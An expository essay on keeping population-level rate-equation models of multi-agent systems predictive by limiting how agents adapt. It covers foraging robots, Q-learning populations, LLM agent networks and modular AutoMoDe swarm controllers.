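# Limiting how agents adapt so that population-level models stay predictive

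## Population-level models and how adaptation breaks them

A population-level model forecasts how many members of a large group will be in each of a few conditions over time, without following any one member. Epidemiologists use such models to project the number of infected people, chemists the course of a reaction, and roboticists how many robots in a swarm will be searching, carrying objects or blocking one another. These models are also called macroscopic, while models that simulate every agent separately are called microscopic. An agent is anything that takes in information about its surroundings and acts on it, such as a robot, a trading program or an assistant built on a language model.

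Such a model takes little computation to solve, and the work does not grow with the size of the group. Its weakness is that its numbers describe how the agents behaved when measured, and many agents adapt. Adaptation means any lasting change in how an agent responds to the same input, whether the change is in its parameters, in a stored memory or in the accumulated text (the context) that a language model reads before it answers. A designer can try to include adaptation in the model or can restrict it. In *Mathematical Analysis of Multi-Agent Systems*, Lerman, Galstyan and Hogg argued for restricting it by building agents that match the model's simplifying assumptions. This may reduce performance, but it makes the group's collective behaviour calculable.

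### From one agent's states to a rate equation

The modeller first lists the states an agent can be in, so that every agent is in exactly one of them at any moment. For foraging robots, Lerman and colleagues used searching, homing (carrying a puck back to base) and avoiding collisions. They counted spotting and gripping a puck as part of searching because both take so little time. The modeller then specifies the transition rates, which are the probabilities per unit of time that an agent in one state moves to another. Finally, the modeller writes a rate equation for the average number of agents in each state, with a positive term for every route into the state and a negative term for every route out.

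Take 100 agents that each work on task A or task B. An agent on B switches to A at a rate a = 0.02 per minute, and an agent on A switches back at a rate b = 0.08 per minute. If x is the share of agents on A, then

dx/dt = a(1 − x) − bx

The left side is how fast the share changes, a(1 − x) is the flow arriving from B, and bx is the flow leaving A. The share stops changing when the two flows match, at x = a/(a + b) = 0.20, or 20 agents. Individuals keep switching, with an average spell of 12.5 minutes on A and 50 minutes on B. If all 100 agents start on B, the equation gives 13 on A after ten minutes and 19 after half an hour.

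The rates in a population-level model of real robots can be calculated from geometry. In *A Macroscopic Analytical Model of Collaboration in Distributed Robotic Systems*, Lerman, Galstyan and colleagues modelled an experiment in which small robots had to pull sticks out of holes, a job that takes two robots. A robot that finds a stick lifts it halfway, waits a set time for a partner, and gives up if none arrives. The rate at which a robot comes upon any given stick, about 0.02 per second, follows from the robots' speed, the width over which they can detect a stick and the size of the arena. The resulting equations reproduced the experimental finding that there is a best waiting time when robots are scarce relative to sticks, but not when they are plentiful.

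A rate equation describes an average over many runs, and any single run wobbles around it. The size of the wobble comes from the master equation, which gives the probability of every possible count. With two tasks and 100 agents there are 101 possible counts, so there are 101 linked equations. Writing P(n) for the probability that exactly n agents are on A:

dP(n)/dt = a(101 − n)P(n − 1) + b(n + 1)P(n + 1) − [a(100 − n) + bn]P(n)

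Probability flows into the count n when one agent joins A at a count of n − 1 or leaves it at a count of n + 1, and flows out when any agent switches at a count of n. Once the group settles, n follows a binomial distribution with mean 20 and standard deviation √(100 × 0.2 × 0.8) = 4.

We get the rate equation from the master equation by multiplying each probability by its count and adding the results. This step is exact in the two-task example because no agent's rate depends on what the others are doing, but usually some rate does. Suppose agents on B switched only when they met someone already on A. The flow would then depend on the product n(100 − n), and the average count does not determine the average of that product. The standard remedy is the mean-field approximation, which puts the average count into the formula as though every run had that count. In effect, each agent meets the average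 state of the population instead of particular others. If the count has a mean of 20 and a standard deviation of 4, the approximation gives 1,600 for the product, compared with a true average of 1,584. If the standard deviation is 13, the true average is 1,431 and the approximation is 12 per cent too high. The approximation suits distributions with a single narrow peak, as Lerman and colleagues note, and gets worse as the peak spreads.

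### The assumptions

To write such an equation, the modeller must know the rates, and the rates must stay constant. An agent on task B switches at 0.02 per minute whatever it did yesterday. This is the Markov property, that what happens next depends only on the present state. Lerman and colleagues relax it slightly by letting a rate depend on how long an agent has been in its present state, as with the robot waiting at its stick, but they say that agents with memory or learning fall outside the simple models. A modeller can always count the contents of memory as part of the state, but this multiplies the number of states. An agent that remembers whether each of its last ten attempts succeeded has 1,024 possible memories, so the two-task model would need 2,048 states instead of two.

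Using one rate for all agents means treating them as alike. Lerman, Martinoli and Galstyan point out in *A Review of Probabilistic Macroscopic Models for Swarm Robotic Systems* that each parameter in their models is the mean of some real feature, such as speed, and that the models leave out the variation around that mean. If there are two or three known kinds of agent, each kind can have its own set of equations, but there is no similarly easy fix when every agent differs a little.

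The agents must also act largely independently. Galstyan, Hogg and Lerman explain in *Modeling and Mathematical Analysis of Swarms of Microscopic Robots* that a model can track counts instead of individuals because, when many agents run the same controller independently, the law of large numbers makes runs of the swarm nearly identical.

Models with uniform rates also assume that a group is well mixed, so that any agent is as likely to meet one member as another. Robots that wander at random come close to this, but in an overcrowded arena they can clump together, which makes the uniform rates wrong. Networks cause the same problem for language-model agents. In *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents*, Baumann and Starnini (2026) put 1,000 agents on a simulated social network and let each decide whether to reshare a post, knowing only how many of its contacts had done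 so. When 2 of an agent's 10 contacts had reshared the post, the agent did so at most 1 per cent of the time. When 20 of 100 had, which is the same fraction, it did so between 20 and 94 per cent of the time, depending on the post. Forecasts based on a single averaged response were inaccurate, especially on networks where some agents had far more contacts than others. When Baumann and Starnini measured the response separately for each number of contacts, mean-field theory closely reproduced the cascades, including their tipping point.

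*Physics of Agents* (2026) also takes the network into account. Its model gives each agent a built-in leaning on a question and a pressure from its neighbours. Once fitted, the model predicts collective opinion on questions and types of network that weren't used to fit it. This is good evidence that compact models can work for such agents, but weaker evidence about agents that have kept learning since the fit.

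Finally, chance fluctuations must be small enough to ignore. For independent agents, the standard deviation of the share falls with the square root of the group's size, from four percentage points with 100 agents to 0.4 with 10,000. In their swarm review, Lerman and colleagues report quantitative agreement between a detailed model and simulated robots in groups as small as eight, though they add that discrepancies usually grow as swarms shrink. Very large fluctuations would require unexpectedly strong correlation between agents, which they thought unlikely where agents are fairly independent and respond to a few local signals. That assumption is reasonable for simple robots but much less so for agents that learn from a shared source.

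### What "predictive" means

Whether a model is predictive depends on how much error its user can tolerate, and for how long. *The ecological forecast horizon, and examples of its uses and determinants* (Petchey, Pontarp and colleagues, 2015) defines a forecast horizon as the time at which the average quality of a forecast falls below a threshold. The horizon can also be measured along axes other than time. For example, a forecast of species numbers might hold only up to 5 °C of warming. The validity range of a population-level model is the set of conditions under which its forecast error stays below a stated tolerance for a stated time.

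Suppose the user of the two-task model can tolerate an error of ten agents over a working day. With the original rates, fewer than one reading in a hundred misses the forecast of 20 by more than ten. If b stays at 0.08, the average remains within ten of the forecast as long as a is between about 0.009 and 0.034 per minute. A designer who wants to keep the forecast should limit learning so that a stays well inside this range, because at either end about half of all readings would miss by more than ten.

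How long a forecast stays useful also depends on the quantity being forecast. Petchey and colleagues simulated competing species and made forecasts with a model that never included evolution. When the simulated species did not evolve, forecasts of one species' abundance and of total biomass stayed useful for about equally long. When the species did evolve, forecasts of total biomass stayed useful consistently longer than those of abundance, perhaps because one species' gain made up for another's loss.

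Mathematical guarantees for rate equations also have time limits. Thomas Kurtz's classic theorems describe large random populations well over fixed, finite time intervals, as *Convergence to equilibrium for density dependent Markov jump processes* (2025) notes. *Differential equation approximations for Markov chains* (Darling and Norris, 2007) gives an explicit bound on the chance that the real process strays more than a tolerance ε from the equation at any moment up to a time t₀. The bound is useful if the group starts close to the model's starting point, if individual moves add little noise, and if the gap between the group's true average rate of change and the equation's, added up over the whole period, stays small. The starting error and the accumulated gap can each be at most εe^(−Kt₀)/3, where K measures how sharply the equation's rate of change responds to the share, so the allowance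 shrinks exponentially as the forecast gets longer.

This guarantee is very cautious in practice. For the two-task model, where K is 0.10 per minute, the theorem requires more than 400,000 agents to bring the chance that a ten-minute forecast is off by more than ten percentage points below 5 per cent. This is because the proof lets errors grow as fast as they possibly could, whereas this particular equation damps them. The theorem is more useful for separating two sources of error. Noise from individual moves fades as the group grows, but an error in the equation's rate of change, which is the kind that unmodelled adaptation causes, remains however many agents are added.

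### Three ways adaptation breaks the model

The most obvious failure is a change in the rates, which the model assumes are known and stable. Suppose the agents discover that task A offers a higher reward, and a doubles to 0.04. The share on A then settles at 0.04/0.12 = 0.33. If the change is sudden, the average number of agents on A passes 30, the edge of the tolerance, in under twelve minutes. Once the group has settled, more than 70% of readings fall outside the tolerance. If a and b had both doubled, the agents would have switched twice as often, but the share would have stayed at 0.20. So some forecasts can stay accurate after behaviour changes, and a settled count that looks right does not prove that the rates are unchanged.

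Memory can also make a population-level model fail, even without any steady trend, because a rate that depends on an agent's past is no longer a single number. For example, an agent might consider a post three times, with a 20 per cent chance of sharing it each time it makes a fresh decision. If it decides afresh every time, the probability that it shares the post at least once is 1 − 0.8³ ≈ 0.49. If it remembers its first refusal and sticks to it, the probability is 0.20.

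Adaptation can also make the agents' histories correlated. Suppose they all learn from one shared log, so that a bad hour on task A leads many of them to avoid it at once, while each agent still spends a fifth of its time there in the long run. The average number on task A remains 20, but if the correlation between any two agents is 0.1, the standard deviation rises from 4 to 13, and errors of ten agents become common. This violates the assumptions of independent actions and small fluctuations. A bigger group no longer helps much. With 10,000 agents, the share on task A would still have a standard deviation of nearly 13 percentage points, against 0.4 for independent agents. Where agents also influence each other's rates, the wider spread makes the mean-field approximation inaccurate as well, so the forecast of the average is also wrong.

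Agents that start out alike may also come to differ, which violates the assumption that agents are similar. Suppose experience turns half the group into specialists who leave task A at a rate of 0.01 per minute, while the other half leave at 0.15. The average leaving rate is still 0.08, so a model that uses the average still forecasts 20 agents on A. But the specialists spend two-thirds of their time there and the others about an eighth, so the true figure is 39. The error persists even after every agent has stopped learning. Measuring the leaving rate again helps only if the modeller samples the right agents. Slow leavers accumulate on task A, so sampling only the agents working there would give a rate of 0.03.

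Language-model agents in ordinary use can be affected by all of this at once. Baumann and Starnini gave their agents no memory and only a minimal persona, and they say forecast and simulation should agree closely when agents respond only to what the measurement records. They point out that a richer persona makes the response differ from agent to agent, and that memory makes an agent's successive decisions depend on each other. They propose refining the measurement step by step, first with one response for each persona and then with one that depends on the agent's history, until forecast and simulation agree. Even without those refinements, they needed about two million queries for each post to cover agents with up to 155 contacts.

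## Deciding which adaptation the model can include

The designer must decide how to handle each thing an agent can change, which may include its current task, the contents of its memory, the numbers in its decision rule, the rule itself and the range of actions open to it. The designer can include the change in the model as an extra state or equation, forbid it, or permit it within limits. Baumann and Starnini's proposal to measure a separate response for each history is one way to handle such a change.

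A model can usually include an adaptation if someone can write down how the change happens and the modeller can average it over the group without knowing which agent did what. A robot that counts the last ten objects it saw and switches task with a matching probability meets both conditions, while an assistant that retrains itself every night on its own conversations meets neither. However, forbidding a change also gives up its benefits. Galstyan and Lerman (2004), in *Analysis of a stochastic model of adaptive task allocation in robots*, note that adaptation lets a group respond to new conditions and keep working when a sizeable fraction of its members fail.

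### A window of recent observations

*Analysis of Dynamic Task Allocation in Multi-Robot Systems* (Lerman, Jones and colleagues, 2006) includes one kind of adaptation in its model. Twenty robots forage in an arena with 50 red and green pucks. Each robot collects one colour at a time, and the designer wants the share of robots collecting red to equal the share of pucks that are red. No robot knows the share of red pucks, and the robots don't send each other messages. Every 2 metres, a robot looks ahead, adds the pucks it sees to a list and drops the oldest entries. This list is its memory window, the most recent observations an agent keeps and uses to make decisions.

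After each look, the robot decides whether to change colour. It switches to the other colour with a probability equal to that colour's share of its window. With seven red pucks and three green ones in the window, a green robot switches to red with probability 0.7, and a red robot switches to green with probability 0.3. If the window is empty, the robot keeps its colour. Only the contents of the window change, so the designers had ruled out most forms of learning before they wrote an equation.

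Let p be the share of robots on red and ε the rate at which a robot makes decisions. Then

dp/dt = ε(1 − p)f(green→red) − εp f(red→green)

where each f is a switching probability. This has the same form as the earlier two-task equation, except that the rates now depend on what each robot has recently seen. To average over the robots, the modeller needs the probability of every possible window.

Lerman and colleagues treated sightings as a Poisson process, in which pucks turn up independently at a steady average rate. They calculated the rate from geometry. A robot sees 5 metres ahead through an angle of 60 degrees, which is 13.1 square metres of a 315-square-metre arena, so an average look takes in 2.1 of the 50 pucks. If the window covers h looks and a share μ of the pucks is red, it contains on average 2.1μh red pucks and 2.1(1 − μ)h green ones. Multiplying the two Poisson probabilities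 gives the chance of any particular combination. (The simulated robots kept a fixed number of pucks, whereas the model keeps a fixed stretch of time, but this matters little for long windows.)

A robot's windows at successive decisions are nearly the same. A window of 100 pucks gains about two between one decision and the next, so 98 entries carry over, and this overlap makes the exact equation very hard to solve. Lerman and colleagues therefore used the annealed approximation, which ignores the correlation between an agent's successive histories. It treats each decision as though the robot had drawn a fresh window at random. The average probability of switching from green to red is then μ times the chance that the window isn't empty, which is 1 − e^(−2.1h). A window of three looks is empty only 0.2 per cent of the time, so for practical purposes the equation becomes

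dp/dt = ε(m − p)

where m is the average red share of the pucks over the period that the window covers.

This approximation can be badly wrong in other settings. If the specialists in the two-task example were slow to leave task A because of long-lasting memories, the approximation would still give every agent the average leaving rate, and the forecast would be 20 agents on A instead of 39.

The robots' switching rule happens to avoid this problem. A robot with seven red pucks out of ten will choose red with probability 0.7, whichever colour it was on before. The overlap between windows therefore can't bias the average, although it makes each robot's successive choices more alike.

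The equation also gives the group's response time when the red share of the pucks suddenly changes. The average m changes linearly over a time h as new sightings replace old ones, and p follows it with a lag of about 1/ε. If the robots make many decisions within one window (εh much greater than 1), the group takes about h to reach the new division. If they make far less than one decision per window (εh much less than 1), the gap between p and the new division shrinks as e^(−εt), so the response takes about 1/ε.

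The simulated robots moved at 0.2 metres per second and so decided every ten seconds. At 2.1 pucks per look, a window of 50 pucks covers about four minutes, which makes εh about 24. If the red share of the pucks jumps from 30 to 80 per cent, then in the model the robots are still two percentage points short of 80 per cent once the window has refilled. Halving the window would almost halve the response time, but having the robots decide twice as often would shorten it by only a few seconds.

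Lerman and colleagues tested the forecast in a simulator that reproduces the robots' sensors and physical movement. All 20 robots began set to collect red pucks, in an arena where 30 per cent of the pucks were red. The researchers raised the red share to 80 per cent after 500 seconds and lowered it to 50 per cent after 1,000. They tried windows of 10, 50 and 100 pucks and averaged ten runs for each. The forecasts closely matched these averages without any fitted parameters.

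They also compared the run-to-run variation with the model. Because the robots act independently, the number of robots on red should follow a binomial distribution. For the ten-puck window, histograms of 300 readings had about the right spread. But they centred the theoretical curves on the averages in the data, which were 0.28, 0.47 and 0.70 for red shares of 0.30, 0.50 and 0.80, so the comparison tested only the spread.

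At the 80 per cent puck share, the model's average would have been 16 robots on red, while the simulation had 14. This difference of ten percentage points is unlikely to be chance, because ten runs of 20 robots would give a standard error of only about three points even if no robot had changed colour during the readings. The authors do not explain the difference. An error of two robots in 20 may be acceptable, but a model can be biased even if it has no fitted parameters.

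### When the robots also watch one another

In a second version each robot carries a beacon showing which colour it is collecting, and other robots keep a window of the beacons they have seen. Lerman and Galstyan (2003), in *Macroscopic analysis of adaptive task allocation in robots*, had already described the idea: a robot that finds too few others on one colour may switch to fill the gap. In the 2006 version, a robot on green switches to red with probability

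m̂ · g(m̂ − n̂)

where m̂ is the red share of the pucks it has seen, n̂ is the red share of the robots it has seen, and g is larger when red is short of robots. Lerman and colleagues tried a linear g, equal to the shortage or to zero if there is none, and an exponential one, g(z) = 100^z/100. With 80 per cent red pucks and 30 per cent red robots, a green robot switches with probability 0.40 under the linear rule and 0.08 under the exponential one.

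The group still settles where the share of red robots equals the share of red pucks, but it now overshoots first. Each robot's count of the others is partly out of date, so robots keep switching to red after enough robots are red. Once their windows show the surplus, some of them switch back. These oscillations die away in both the simulation and the model. They are much stronger under the linear rule, which also reaches the target faster for moderate windows.

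The share of red robots changes at random as robots switch, so a Poisson process with a known rate no longer describes sightings of red robots. The model therefore had to be cruder. It uses the group's average over the window instead of each robot's observations, and the true puck shares instead of the robots' estimates.

They then had to fit the window length. For real windows of 10, 50 and 100, the model needed windows of 2, 8 and 16, about a fifth to a sixth of the real length. Part of the difference arises because the robots count objects while the model counts looks, and a look takes in about two objects. The paper suggests that overlapping views might explain the rest, because a robot moves only 2 metres between looks but sees 5 metres ahead. That explanation seems incomplete, because overlap reduces the number of independent sightings in a window but doesn't shorten the time the window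 covers, and that time is what delays the robots' reactions in the equation. The paper calls for experiments in which robots travel farther between looks.

Without the fit, the model could forecast where the group would settle and which rule would oscillate more, but it could not reliably forecast the timing.

These experiments are only weak evidence that adaptation to the environment is easier to model than adaptation to other adapting agents, because the second differed from the first in more than what the robots observed. It also used a rule that responds unevenly to errors. Suppose half the robots see red as ten percentage points short and the other half see it as ten points over. The average shortage is zero, so under the linear rule the model predicts that no robots switch to red, although the green robots that see a shortage do switch. Some of the mismatch may come from averaging the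 observations before applying the rule.

The environment in the first experiment was also unusually simple, because the simulator replaced every collected puck with another of the same colour. Otherwise, robots collecting red pucks would have used them up, and every robot would have responded to the others' work even without observing any beacons. The first case was easy because nothing the robots did could change what they later observed. A designer should therefore look for feedback from behaviour to observation, whether through other agents or the environment.

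### Population models of learners

A model can be accurate despite feedback. *Modelling the Dynamics of Multiagent Q-Learning in Repeated Symmetric Games* (Hu, Leung and Leung, 2019) models a population in which the agents adapt entirely to one another. The agents use Q-learning, a standard method in which each agent keeps a running estimate, called a Q-value, of each action's payoff. When an action yields a payoff r, the agent changes that action's Q-value to (1 − η)Q + ηr. The step size η, or learning rate, sets how far each update moves the Q-value towards r. The agent picks actions with probabilities proportional to e^(τQ), so a higher τ means less experimenting. With τ = 2 and two actions whose Q-values are 2 and 1, it picks the action with the higher Q-value 88 per cent of the time.

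Following 1,000 such agents with two actions each would take 2,000 linked equations. The mean-field approximation reduces this to three. In every round an agent plays many randomly chosen opponents, so its average payoff is close to what it would earn against one fictitious opponent who plays the population's average mix of actions, x̄. The model then tracks the density ρ, the share of agents with each combination of Q-values:

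v_j = η x_j [r_j(x̄) − Q_j]

∂ρ/∂t = −Σ_j ∂(ρv_j)/∂Q_j

x̄ = ∫ x(Q) ρ(Q, t) dQ

The top line gives the average speed at which an agent revises its Q-value for action j. This speed is the step size times the probability x_j of choosing that action, times the gap between the payoff and the current estimate. The middle line describes how the density of agents shifts at those speeds, with no agents created or lost. The bottom line averages all agents' choices to give the new mix of actions, which determines the payoffs.

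Hu and colleagues compared the model with simulations of 1,000 agents in four games, including the prisoner's dilemma, and ran each setting 100 times. The simulated average Q-values generally matched the model's curves. Results were the same whether an agent played 50 opponents in a round or all 999. The stag hunt has two stable outcomes, and the agents' initial Q-values affect which one they reach. In that game, the model followed the simulation from several starting points. The model used the agents' own step size and τ, and no parameters were fitted. This is good evidence that a model can still predict a population whose agents adapt to each other, at least when every agent learns by the same known rule and reacts without delay.

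The model must track the right variables, though. An older approach, the replicator equation, tracks only agents' policies, which are their probabilities of choosing each action. Two agents with Q-values of (2, 1) and (5, 4) have the same policy, because only the difference between Q-values matters. If both take the first action and receive a payoff of 3, a step size of 0.1 raises the first agent's estimate for that action to 2.1 and lowers the second's to 4.8. The first agent becomes more likely to repeat the action and the second less likely, but a model that tracks only policies can't represent this difference. The replicator equation also assumes that agents update all their estimates in every round, whereas a Q-learner updates only the estimate for the action it took.

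These errors can reverse a forecast. In *The Dynamics of Q-learning in Population Games*, Hu, Leung and colleagues (2022) simulated 1,000 agents choosing between two computer systems, with payoffs that changed after an initial period. The replicator equation forecast that the population would settle on one system, but in all 100 runs the agents settled on the other. A model that tracked the whole distribution of Q-values described the outcome correctly. According to the paper, such models work well for populations of at least hundreds of agents, but may be inaccurate for dozens or when the distribution of Q-values isn't smooth.

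A designer can also repair such a mismatch by changing how the agents learn to suit the simpler model. Hu and colleagues recount that Kaisers and Tuyls noticed that the replicator equation described Q-learning imperfectly in two-player games, and proposed a modified learning algorithm that follows the equation more closely.

More recent work keeps many of the same assumptions. *Mean Field Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still relies on a very large number of interchangeable agents. *An Evolutionary Computation Framework for Multi-Agent Q-Learning with Mean-Field Environmental Feedback* (2026) lets agents have different numbers of contacts and links them to a changing environment, but still leaves out random fluctuations in learning. *The Dynamics of Policy Gradient in Social Dilemmas with Partner Selection* (2026) keeps a noise term for agents that adjust their policies directly, but its proof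 that cooperation at first increases in a sufficiently varied population holds only below a certain learning rate. In *Learning to cooperate in a changing world* (2026), the agents must learn slowly enough for their environment to settle before their Q-values change much. In these last two papers, limiting the speed of learning makes it possible to include learning in the model.

*Theory of collective learning in populations of adaptive agents* (Jung, Asnacios and colleagues, 2026) shows what happens when that limit is exceeded. Its simulated agents represent simple microrobots that adjust how readily they move so that the group drifts at a target speed. Each agent keeps a running average of its own speed. When two meet, the one whose average is closer to the target is more likely to be the teacher, and the other copies both the teacher's movement setting and its running average.

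The theory tracks the average setting and the variance between agents, because a more varied group learns faster. It described the simulations very well at a teaching rate of 0.02, against a memory refresh rate of 1, but not at a teaching rate of 5. At the higher rate, agents whose memories happened to match the target passed those memories on, so memories throughout the group drew close to the target whatever the agents' settings. Runs differed greatly, some groups split into two clusters of settings, and on average the group had not properly reached its goal after 5,000 time units. The authors conclude that designers should limit the teaching rate.

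Most of the comparable work on language-model agents concerns the naming game, in which pairs of agents try to agree on a word. *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* (2026) treats an agent's bounded memory of past words as its state, and gives each state a fixed probability of choosing one word over the other. The model therefore includes memory, but if there are two words and agents remember their meetings in order, each additional meeting remembered multiplies the number of possible memories by four.

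*Microscopic dynamics of consensus formation in multi-agent LLM Naming Games* (2026) uses just two numbers, the probabilities that an agent accepts a word it already holds and a word it doesn't. It treats both as constant, although the measured rates vary over time. Models of this kind can also identify groups that won't agree. In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (2025), the rate equations produced lasting mixtures of words for a few combinations of language model and word pair, and so did direct simulations of the agents. All three models assume that an agent's response to a given memory stays fixed, so none of them covers a language model whose parameters change during operation.

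### When to enlarge the model

Enlarging the model is most useful when conditions will change in ways the designer can't foresee. If the foraging robots had kept a fixed division of 30 per cent on red, the forecast of that division would have been perfect, but ten of the 20 robots would have collected the wrong colour indefinitely after the pucks changed to 80 per cent red. Robots with a 50-puck window correct most of this mismatch in about four minutes, and the enlarged model covers that period.

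In the three equations for Q-learners, the density has one dimension for every action, so the computation needed grows quickly with the number of actions. With 100 grid points per dimension, two actions need 10,000 cells and five need ten billion. Simulating 1,000 agents with five actions means storing only 5,000 Q-values, so at that size the population-level model has lost its main advantage. The designer could then reduce the number of actions, or have all agents start with the same Q-values, in which case one ordinary equation per action is enough. The modeller must also know how the Q-values are distributed at the start, which is easy for newly built agents but much harder for agents that have been learning for months.

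Restricting the agents is better when nobody can write down the learning rule, when the rule differs from agent to agent, or when one rare event could change everyone at once. It is also better when the forecast has to be ready before the group exists and the enlarged model has a parameter that only simulation can supply, as with the fitted windows. The checklist below applies these tests to common kinds of change. A designer should forbid any change that isn't on the checklist until someone has written an equation for it and checked that equation against simulated agents.

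| What the agent can change | Decision | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Its task, using a window of observations that the group's behaviour doesn't affect | Permit | The switching rule is fixed, and the modeller knows how much time the window covers |
| A short memory with few possible contents | Permit | The model has a state for each possible content, with a measured response |
| Running estimates of what each action pays | Permit | All agents use one known rule with small steps; there are hundreds of agents, few actions and known starting values |
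| Its task, using observations of other agents | Limit | Windows are short and the response to a shortage is mild; the designer simulates the delay before relying on the timing |
| Settings or memories copied from other agents | Limit | Copying is much slower than the refreshing of memory |
| Entries in a log that all agents read | Limit | The model includes the log as a variable, or agents read separate samples of it |
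| Its own step size, window length or switching rule | Forbid during operation | A change requires a new model |
| The set of tasks or actions open to it | Forbid during operation | The model has no state for a new task |
| The parameters of a language model, through training on its own experience | Forbid during operation | After any retraining, the modeller measures the responses again |

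## Building controllers from predefined modules

A designer who forbids agents to change their own rules has to get those rules right before deployment. For robot swarms, this usually means searching for a good controller in simulation and then copying it onto every robot. The simulation is also used to predict what the real swarm will do, and this prediction can fail even if no robot learns. Differences between simulation and the real world, known as the reality gap, can lower the performance of controllers designed in simulation. The gap also matters for population-level models, because a modeller who needs transition rates before the swarm exists may have to take them from a simulation.

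Roboticists at the Université libre de Bruxelles developed AutoMoDe (automatic modular design), a family of design methods intended to reduce this problem. The search may only combine and tune modules that people have written in advance. Each module is either a behaviour or a condition for switching behaviour. *AutoMoDe-Chocolate* (Francesca, Brambilla and colleagues, 2015) compared two AutoMoDe methods, Vanilla and Chocolate, with a neural-network method and with human designers.

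### How AutoMoDe builds a controller

The method starts from a reference model, which lists everything the controller may read from the robot's sensors and everything it may set. The 2015 study used the e-puck, a two-wheeled robot 7 centimetres across. Its controller could read eight proximity sensors, eight light sensors and three ground sensors that distinguish black, grey and white floor. It also received the number of other robots within 70 centimetres and the distance and direction of each. It could set only the speeds of the two wheels, up to 16 centimetres per second forwards or backwards. All these values refreshed every tenth of a second. The e-pucks' hardware allowed them to exchange messages, but the reference model left messages out, which removes one way for the robots' histories to become correlated.

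Vanilla and Chocolate use the same twelve modules. Six are behaviours: exploring at random, standing still, moving towards a light, moving away from it, moving towards other robots and moving away from them. The other six are conditions: black floor, grey floor, white floor, many neighbours, few neighbours, and a fixed probability that doesn't depend on any sensor. The search tunes the parameters that most modules have, such as the strength of the attraction to other robots or the probability of reacting to a black floor.

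The search assembles these modules into a probabilistic finite-state machine, a controller that switches between a few behaviours with set probabilities when conditions are met. It has up to four states, each running one behaviour, and up to four transitions out of each. A module can appear more than once with different parameter values.

Francesca and colleagues give an example with two states. A robot moves towards its neighbours until it finds black floor, and then stops. At each time step while stationary, it sets off again with probability 0.25, or with certainty if the floor is grey. On black floor it therefore stands still for four steps on average, or 0.4 seconds. If it is still on black floor one step after setting off, it stops again, so on a large black patch it would be stationary for four-fifths of the time. A modeller can read the states and some of the switching probabilities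 directly from such a controller and use them to start building a rate equation.

The search compares candidate controllers by running them in ARGoS, a physics-based simulator that adds noise to the sensors and motors. The designer supplies a score for the task, such as the number of robots inside a shelter, added up over the whole run. Vanilla searches with the F-Race algorithm, which draws a set of candidates at random and tests them from one starting arrangement of robots after another. As results come in, a statistical test drops any candidate that is significantly worse than another. The race ends when one candidate remains or the allotted simulation runs are used up.

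Chocolate changes only the search. It runs a series of races, drawing most of the candidates for each new race from close to the survivors of the last one. With either method, the winning controller goes onto the robots unchanged.

### The argument for restricting the controller

Representational power is how wide a range of behaviours a type of controller can express. Francesca and colleagues argue that too much of it makes the reality gap worse. Their argument borrows the bias-variance trade-off from machine learning, and has four premises:

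1. A search keeps whatever raises the simulated score, including behaviour that works only because of errors in the simulator.
2. The more behaviours a type of controller can express, the more likely the search is to find one that depends on such errors.
3. Restricting the controller to predefined modules rules out many of these behaviours, but may also rule out the best solution to the task.
4. For the tasks of interest, avoiding the simulator's errors is worth more than the solutions lost.

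If all four hold, a modular controller should lose less performance than a neural network when it moves to real robots, and may outperform a network that beat it in simulation. In machine learning terms, a powerful controller has high variance, because the result of the search depends heavily on details of the simulator. A restricted controller has less variance but more bias, which is the error that the restriction causes. A search overfits when it adapts too closely to details that won't recur outside its training conditions.

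The first premise is hard to dispute, since every simulator contains errors. The claim about representational power is plausible because a neural network can turn a tiny change in any sensor reading into a change of wheel speed, whereas a modular controller can only choose among behaviours that someone wrote without a particular task in mind. But the number of candidates a search tries should also affect how often it finds the simulator's errors. The last premise needs to be tested by experiment, and whether it holds depends on the modules. Without a module for sensing light, a controller would do badly at any task that required following a lamp, however accurate the simulation.

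### Five tasks on real robots

The rival neural method in the 2015 study was EvoStick, whose controller is a network with 24 inputs, two outputs and no hidden layer, giving it 50 parameters. An evolutionary algorithm starts with 100 random networks and scores each over ten simulated runs. It keeps the best 20, replaces the rest with randomly altered copies of those 20, and repeats. Vanilla and EvoStick each had 200,000 simulation runs per task, enough for about 200 generations in EvoStick.

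Five doctoral students with about two years' experience of swarm robotics each defined a task without knowing which methods the study would compare. Each student then designed controllers for two of the other tasks, writing any code they liked for one and keeping to Vanilla's modules and its limits on states and transitions for the other. They had four hours per task and could watch simulations, but could not test on robots. The automatic methods took about two hours and twenty minutes on a cluster of 400 processor cores.

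Every run used 20 e-pucks in an arena of just under 5 square metres and lasted two minutes. The first experiment tested four methods ten times on each of the five tasks, for a total of 200 runs. The second compared Chocolate, Vanilla and the students restricted to modules in another 150 runs. The table gives the results on real robots.

| Task | First experiment: Vanilla, EvoStick, free students, restricted students | Second experiment: Chocolate, Vanilla, restricted students |
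|---|---|---|
| Gather in a shelter with one open side | Vanilla and restricted students ahead | Chocolate significantly ahead of both |
| Form a connected network covering the largest area | Restricted students and EvoStick ahead; Vanilla significantly better than free students | Chocolate and restricted students level; Vanilla significantly worse |
| Cover the arena but avoid black patches | All within a few centimetres | All medians within 2 centimetres |
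| Cover a white square and surround a black circle | EvoStick significantly worse, with outright failure in four of ten runs; the others level | Chocolate had the best median and was significantly ahead of Vanilla |
| Gather on a black patch with a light as a guide | Vanilla slightly ahead of both groups of students and significantly ahead of EvoStick | Chocolate and Vanilla significantly ahead of restricted students |

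Across the five tasks, the restricted students did significantly better than Vanilla, and both did significantly better than EvoStick and the free students. In the second experiment, Chocolate beat both Vanilla and the restricted students. Chocolate and Vanilla differ only in their search, so Vanilla probably lost to the restricted students because of its search, not its modules. Chocolate was never compared directly with EvoStick or the free students. Francesca and colleagues infer that it is better than the free students because it beat the restricted students, who had beaten the free students.

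The overall comparison ranks the methods, so it shows which did better but not by how much. The reported differences vary widely between tasks. In the arena-coverage task, the score was the average distance from a point on the floor to the nearest permitted robot, and the methods differed by less than half a robot's width. In the task with the square and the circle, EvoStick failed in four runs, and in each of them no robot reached one or both of the targets.

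The students were surprised to do better with twelve modules than with complete freedom. This supports the argument for restriction, but the advantage may have come as much from having good modules as from having fewer options. The modules already included obstacle avoidance, for example, while a student who started from nearly empty code had to write or find it within four hours.

The free students' results also suggest that the reality gap depends on more than representational power. Ordinary program code can express anything that EvoStick's network can, yet in both gathering tasks the free students' controllers were less affected by the gap than EvoStick's. A person with four hours can try only a small fraction of the candidates that an automatic search tries, and so has fewer chances to exploit the simulator's errors. A designer who must use a neural network might therefore reduce the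 gap by stopping the search early.

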